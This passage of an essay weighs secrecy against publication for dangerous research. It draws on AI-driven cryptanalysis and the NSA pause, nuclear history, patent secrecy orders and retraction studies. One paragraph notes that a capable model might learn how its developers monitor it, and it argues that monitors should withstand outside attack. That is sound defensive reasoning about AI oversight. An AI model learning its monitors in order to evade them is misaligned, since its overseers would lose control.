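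The main reason is that replacing cryptography takes years. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities want organisations to finish moving to post-quantum systems by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. A published method might help attackers immediately, while many defenders would need until 2031 to respond.

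The methods probably won't stay secret for four years, but a shorter delay would help too, because each month lets more organisations change to a new system. Changing won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. For those messages, a later discovery is better mainly because many secrets become less sensitive with time.

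VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that intelligence officials also feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration therefore asked them to stop working on it.

### Withholding results and stopping research

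Stopping research goes further than keeping its results private. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and accepts that defenders sometimes need time before a discovery becomes public. But Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, thinks slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things, and she doubts that a few companies or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more work on cryptography.

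Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser to explain why they test their models for these abilities. Her argument supports looking for weaknesses and is compatible with withholding the methods, but it is much harder to reconcile with pausing the research. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering requiring security clearances and a rule giving it the first look at any significant code-breaking result.

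One of those sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The other source said some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

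Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, expects the Chinese lag to be closer to 12 months and thinks the pause could gain anywhere from a few months to a year or two. Research that nobody has done can't be stolen, but a thief could steal the models and ask them to do it. Meanwhile, the models are improving at everything else, including mathematics. If the companies restart later with much stronger models, they may break many systems quickly. This is the same kind of overhang that Christiano described for AI agents. Mowshowitz still thinks a pause could be worth these drawbacks if the consequences of a break were bad enough, and supports letting the government decide.

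Some AI safety advocates see a precedent. Nate Soares of MIRI remarked that governments can apparently regulate mathematics after all, and Evan Miyazono said he would believe that officials understood the danger when they required clearances for all AI capability research. So far, the precedent involves only three companies, all willing to cooperate, and has lasted only a couple of months. A rule for all capability research would have to cover far more people, many of whom would have strong commercial reasons to resist.

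### Ciphers and AI designs

A published cipher is usually a defence, and criticism either improves it or leads people to stop using it. But someone who repairs a flawed AI design may make a dangerous system possible. The success of open cryptography is therefore poor evidence for publishing flawed designs for more capable AI.

The NSA's position in the 1970s is a closer match. Its analysts wanted to read foreign messages, so they saw better ciphers as more dangerous and thought academics who corrected each other's mistakes were making the problem worse. Someone who fears advanced AI is in much the same position when readers help fix a design. The academics answered, with good reason, that banks and ordinary people needed strong ciphers too. Someone who publishes an AI design can give a similar answer if it has large benefits, but has to show that they justify the added danger.

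Flawed AI designs also resemble flawed attacks such as Chen's. If someone repairs an attack, every system it works against becomes less safe. Cryptographers publish most attacks anyway because defenders can usually switch to longer keys or another scheme, but nobody has such a remedy for more capable AI.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies more directly to the safeguards around AI. People who want to misuse a model will try to learn how its filters work, and a sufficiently capable model might learn how its developers monitor it. A monitor that works only while its design is secret deserves about as little trust as the police radio cipher. Developers should let outsiders attack a monitor before depending on it, though they may need to fix the worst weaknesses before publishing them.

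## Secrecy and error in nuclear research and patent records

In three cases from nuclear research, someone's error might have kept others from a dangerous technology. German physicists gave up on a useful material during the Second World War, partly because of a misleading measurement. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from publishing a partly incorrect article about the hydrogen bomb. Two decades later the CIA gave Iran deliberately flawed plans. These cases can't show how much secrecy slows research in general, but economists have measured that using patents and retracted papers.

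### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main choices during the Second World War were heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite. But tiny amounts of boron in graphite can absorb enough neutrons to stop the reactor from working.

In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University found that carbon itself absorbs few neutrons. Fermi wanted to publish the result, as physicists normally did, but Szilard and their dean, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested German graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator. Reed's *Walther Bothe's Graphite* (2020) describes their experiment as well designed but spoiled by impurities. In *Piles of piles* (2020), which compares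 wartime reactor research in several countries, Reed writes that the Germans then dropped graphite. They came to depend on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply.

Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German programme, later blamed Bothe's measurement. Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). American manufacturers could make unusually pure graphite from petroleum, whereas German graphite came from coal and contained more boron. Bothe's sample had more boron than any graphite Fermi considered, so Bothe was right that it was unsuitable. Both countries also used a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, so the American data weren't fully reliable either. A summary of the work in the journal EPJ H, *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear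 program*, calls dropping graphite a rational response to a shortage of pure material. Other physicists have argued that a reactor could have run even on Bothe's graphite.

In Germany, the physicist Wilhelm Hanle also seems to have found the error quickly. In 1941 he pointed out that impurities could explain the result, but the army decided that making pure enough graphite would cost too much. For AI designs, the equivalent would be a reader finding a bug that the programme then decides is too expensive to fix.

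The mistake probably protected the Allies less than the popular story suggests. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports that historians generally accept Mark Walker's explanation that German officials and scientists didn't expect a bomb to be ready in time for the war. A working graphite reactor might have changed their minds, but nobody can know.

American secrecy may have mattered more than Bothe's error. If Fermi had published, the German army would have known that graphite could work and might have thought it worth the money. Secrecy left Bothe's discouraging result in place. An AI company could be in the same position if it privately knows that a dangerous method works while a public paper reports that it fails. Correcting the paper would be good scientific practice, but it would also give competitors a reason to try the method again.

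Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He could tell from the missing papers that the subject had become important, though he had no design to copy.

### The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, an anti-nuclear activist, had put the explanation together from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that official secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate.

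The government asked a court to block publication of the article, and in March a federal judge temporarily did so. He was essentially concerned about the counterfactual speed-up, that the article might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner. He didn't think it would let somebody build one at home.

Morland had got part of the mechanism wrong, and he published a correction shortly after the article came out. The government sued because it thought the article gave away too much despite the error. The article could be useful even with a mistake in it, as a buggy AI design can be. Readers could also tell from the lawsuit that an amateur's guess was close enough to alarm people who knew the real mechanism.

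In September 1979, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter contained much of the same information as Morland's article, so the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The courts never settled whether the government can treat privately developed ideas about nuclear weapons as secret from the start.

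Morland's mistake probably protected nobody, because any country with the physicists and factories needed to use a correct description of a hydrogen bomb could also have found the mistake. The scarcity of nuclear material and the difficulty of first building an ordinary atomic bomb gave much better protection.

### Operation Merlin

In 2000, as part of Operation Merlin, a Russian engineer working for the CIA delivered plans for part of a nuclear weapon to Iran's mission in Vienna. The CIA had put errors in the plans so that Iranian scientists would waste time on something that didn't work.

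The journalist James Risen revealed the operation in a 2006 book. In his account, the engineer noticed a flaw almost as soon as he saw the plans. CIA officers told him to deliver them anyway, and he enclosed a letter hinting that something was wrong. Risen thought the Iranians might have found the errors and learned from the rest of the plans.

The CIA responded that every chapter of the book contained serious inaccuracies. In 2015 a jury convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer who had worked on the operation, of leaking details of it to Risen. Government witnesses at the trial defended the operation as carefully planned. Outsiders still don't know whether Iran used the plans, so they can't tell whether the errors delayed its programme, helped it or had no effect.

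If Risen is right, the courier's reaction is a warning to anyone who relies on a flaw to make a design safe. But a reader who spots one flaw may not find them all. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of finding each flaw. It would fully repair a design with one flaw four times out of five, but a design with ten independent flaws only about one time in nine. That is just under the one-in-seven threshold at which the popular wrong idea in the speed-up model stops being a useful false lead.

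An accidental bug in an AI design is likely to give much weaker protection than the CIA hoped to get from the flaws it planted. A government agency can plant many flaws and ask its own experts to look for them before it delivers the plans, whereas an AI researcher's design usually has one or two accidental flaws, and the researcher doesn't know how hard they are to find. Readers can also test most small AI designs within days, while Iran would have needed special materials and equipment to test a weapon part.

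### Patents under secrecy orders

Patent records give a better idea of the average effect of secrecy because they cover thousands of inventions. Economists usually measure an invention's influence by counting how many later patents cite it. This measure is imperfect, but a patent that nobody cites probably led to little further work.

The US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. During the Second World War, it issued such orders for more than 11,000 applications, or about one in 25, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. Officials mainly considered whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether it could be useful to the enemy. They tended to leave orders in place because that felt safer. On 30 November 1945, the government lifted almost all the remaining orders.

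Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to compare long and short periods of secrecy. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years by then, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross found 6,353 secret applications that had become patents by 1979 and compared them with ordinary patents of the same kind and year.

Among companies that did no research for the wartime government, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for citations to ordinary patents. The difference came mostly from citations in patents filed three or four years after the original. Secrecy therefore seems to have held back improvements for a few years, but the inventions were not permanently lost.

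Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies that received many secrecy orders in one area, especially small companies, were less likely to patent in that area again, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues included almost none of the new terms from secret patents, compared with about 10% of other new chemical terms.

The secrecy orders kept information from spreading. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only after the war. This is fairly good evidence that thousands of inventions can be kept secret for several years, although it doesn't show what foreign spies knew.

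Gross found no such loss of citations for companies with government research contracts, a more encouraging result for people who favour limited sharing. These companies could ask for permission to show secret inventions to trusted partners. That may be why their inventions still led to further work, though the companies differed from others in many other ways.

The study's main weakness is that it misses the earliest follow-on work, because the patent office began printing citations only in February 1947. Gross also can't be sure whether companies invented less or just patented less. The study found an effect on whether a patent received its first one or two citations, but no detectable effect on whether it became highly cited. Perhaps people who could use the most important inventions found them anyway, or perhaps there were too few such inventions to detect an effect.

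De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied more recent orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at the older public patents that each secret invention had built on. If secrecy breaks a chain of inventions, those older patents should also receive fewer new citations.

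The main comparison covered 505 older patents linked to inventions that stayed secret for more than three years, and 1,244 similar patents linked to inventions that became public normally. Both groups had received the same number of citations before the secrecy orders. During the secrecy period, the patents linked to secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations each, which is 41% of the average for the whole sample, or about 36% of the average for the comparison group. The estimated loss was 29% with a statistical method better suited to counts. The gap didn't close in the five years after the secrecy ended.

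The researchers also checked orders that lasted less than a year and found no clear difference. They should have had no effect, since patents at the time usually took about two years to become public anyway. The main weakness is again that companies in sensitive fields may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. This does not seem to explain everything, because the drop was larger among other companies than among defence contractors, which knew most about secrecy orders and so should have shown the biggest drop.

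### Publishing patents earlier

Most research secrets aren't kept for years under threat of prison, so a modest change in publication timing may be more relevant to an AI researcher considering whether to delay a paper. Until 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing. A law then required it to publish most applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, fearing it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

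In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) studied a new US law that made patent applications public sooner. They compared 316,563 US applications with European applications for the same inventions. Europe had always required publication after 18 months, so they used the European "twins" to estimate what would have happened without the US law. After the change, US patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years. In the working paper, they estimated that the law brought publication forward by about two years on average, but in the 2023 published version they put it at about a year and a half.

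Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplicated work. The most similar inventions became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Companies that had faced longer delays increased their research spending by about 4% for each 16 months or so of extra delay that the law removed. In *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, Baruffaldi and Simeth compared patents filed just before and just after the change. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, they also found that more information flowed from patents.

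The weakness of the twin comparison is that each invention was already public in Europe. If many American inventors routinely read European applications, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of American publication, and the true effect of making an invention public for the first time would be larger than 14.7%.

In the study, publishing ordinary inventions, most of them minor, led to measurably more work by other people. This is evidence against the view that publishing one more design changes nothing. Whether the extra work is good depends on whether the technology is useful or dangerous, and the study can't be used to determine which is true of an AI design.

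### What happens after a retraction

Patent law requires an inventor to explain an invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, so patents mostly describe designs that work. Retracted papers are closer to flawed AI designs. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,104 biomedical papers retracted by 2009. It used an automated search to find papers on closely related subjects, then compared citations to them with citations to neighbouring papers in the same journals.

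| Papers | Change in citations after a retraction |
| --- | --- |
| The retracted papers | 69% fewer |
| Related papers, all retractions | 6% fewer |
| Related papers, after deliberate deception | 8% fewer |
| Related papers, after honest mistakes | No average decline |
| Related papers, citations by companies | No clear decline |

The last three rows cover only retractions in which the results were clearly unreliable. The authors or journals took more than three years on average to withdraw these papers. After the retractions, other scientists published about 27% fewer new papers in the affected areas than in comparable ones.

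Azoulay and colleagues think that scientists avoid areas related to retracted papers partly to protect their reputations. Retractions for fraud drove people away from related work, but retractions for honest mistakes did not, and academics reacted more than companies did. A researcher who publishes a flawed AI design in good faith and later withdraws it should therefore expect people to stop using the design, but not to leave the subject. Companies looking for a better training method would have even less reason to leave.

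Scientists can also abandon useful findings along with false ones. In 2005 the South Korean researcher Woo-Suk Hwang reported that his team had made stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The claim was fraudulent, and many researchers moved away from the subject after the paper's retraction. In 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of the team's lesser claims contained useful insights into another way of making such cells. The retraction had apparently discouraged people from looking for these insights.

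For the same reason, a dangerous AI design could be safer after a public failure, but only until someone, even a single company, examines it again.

The study's main limitation is that it measures what happens when readers learn that a paper is wrong, but not how much time they had already wasted on it or whether the field would have moved faster if nobody had published it. Retractions are also very rare, at about one in 10,000 papers, so most wrong papers stay in the literature with no warning.

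### How far the averages apply to AI

AI research circulates much faster than patents or biomedical journal articles. Researchers post papers online as soon as they finish them, often with code, and readers can start testing the methods within days. Jolicoeur-Martineau published her improvement on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model four months after the original, and two readers found the bug in Chen's lattice algorithm in eight days. Patent applications filed when the two original papers appeared would still have been more than a year from publication.

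Because people read AI papers more quickly than medical papers, a wrong AI design that attracts attention probably wastes less of their time before somebody exposes it. A design with a fixable bug also becomes useful sooner. Both effects make it less likely that publishing flawed work will hold other people back.

The speed of AI research could make secrecy more or less effective than it was for patents. Keeping an AI paper private for six months prevents many readers from using it during that time. However, another group may find the same idea in those months, just as researchers at MIT independently found a form of encryption that British intelligence had kept secret. Secrecy orders mostly covered inventions that took longer to develop than AI ideas do and that fewer people could test.

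The percentages also don't directly measure delay. If secrecy reduced the rate of follow-on work by 41%, work that would have taken 12 months would take about 20. But this assumes that people have no other route to the same system. Citation counts also weight small and large improvements equally, while people worried about dangerous AI care mostly about a few very large ones.

The effect should usually be smaller for a flawed design than for a patented invention, because somebody has to repair the design first. But using a patented invention may require a paid licence, whereas most published AI methods are free. It is hard to tell which difference matters more, so the 15% and 41% figures are not reliable upper or lower limits for AI.

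Finally, secrecy orders had the force of law. By 1941 an inventor who violated one risked up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A researcher who keeps an AI design private has no comparable legal power over anyone else.
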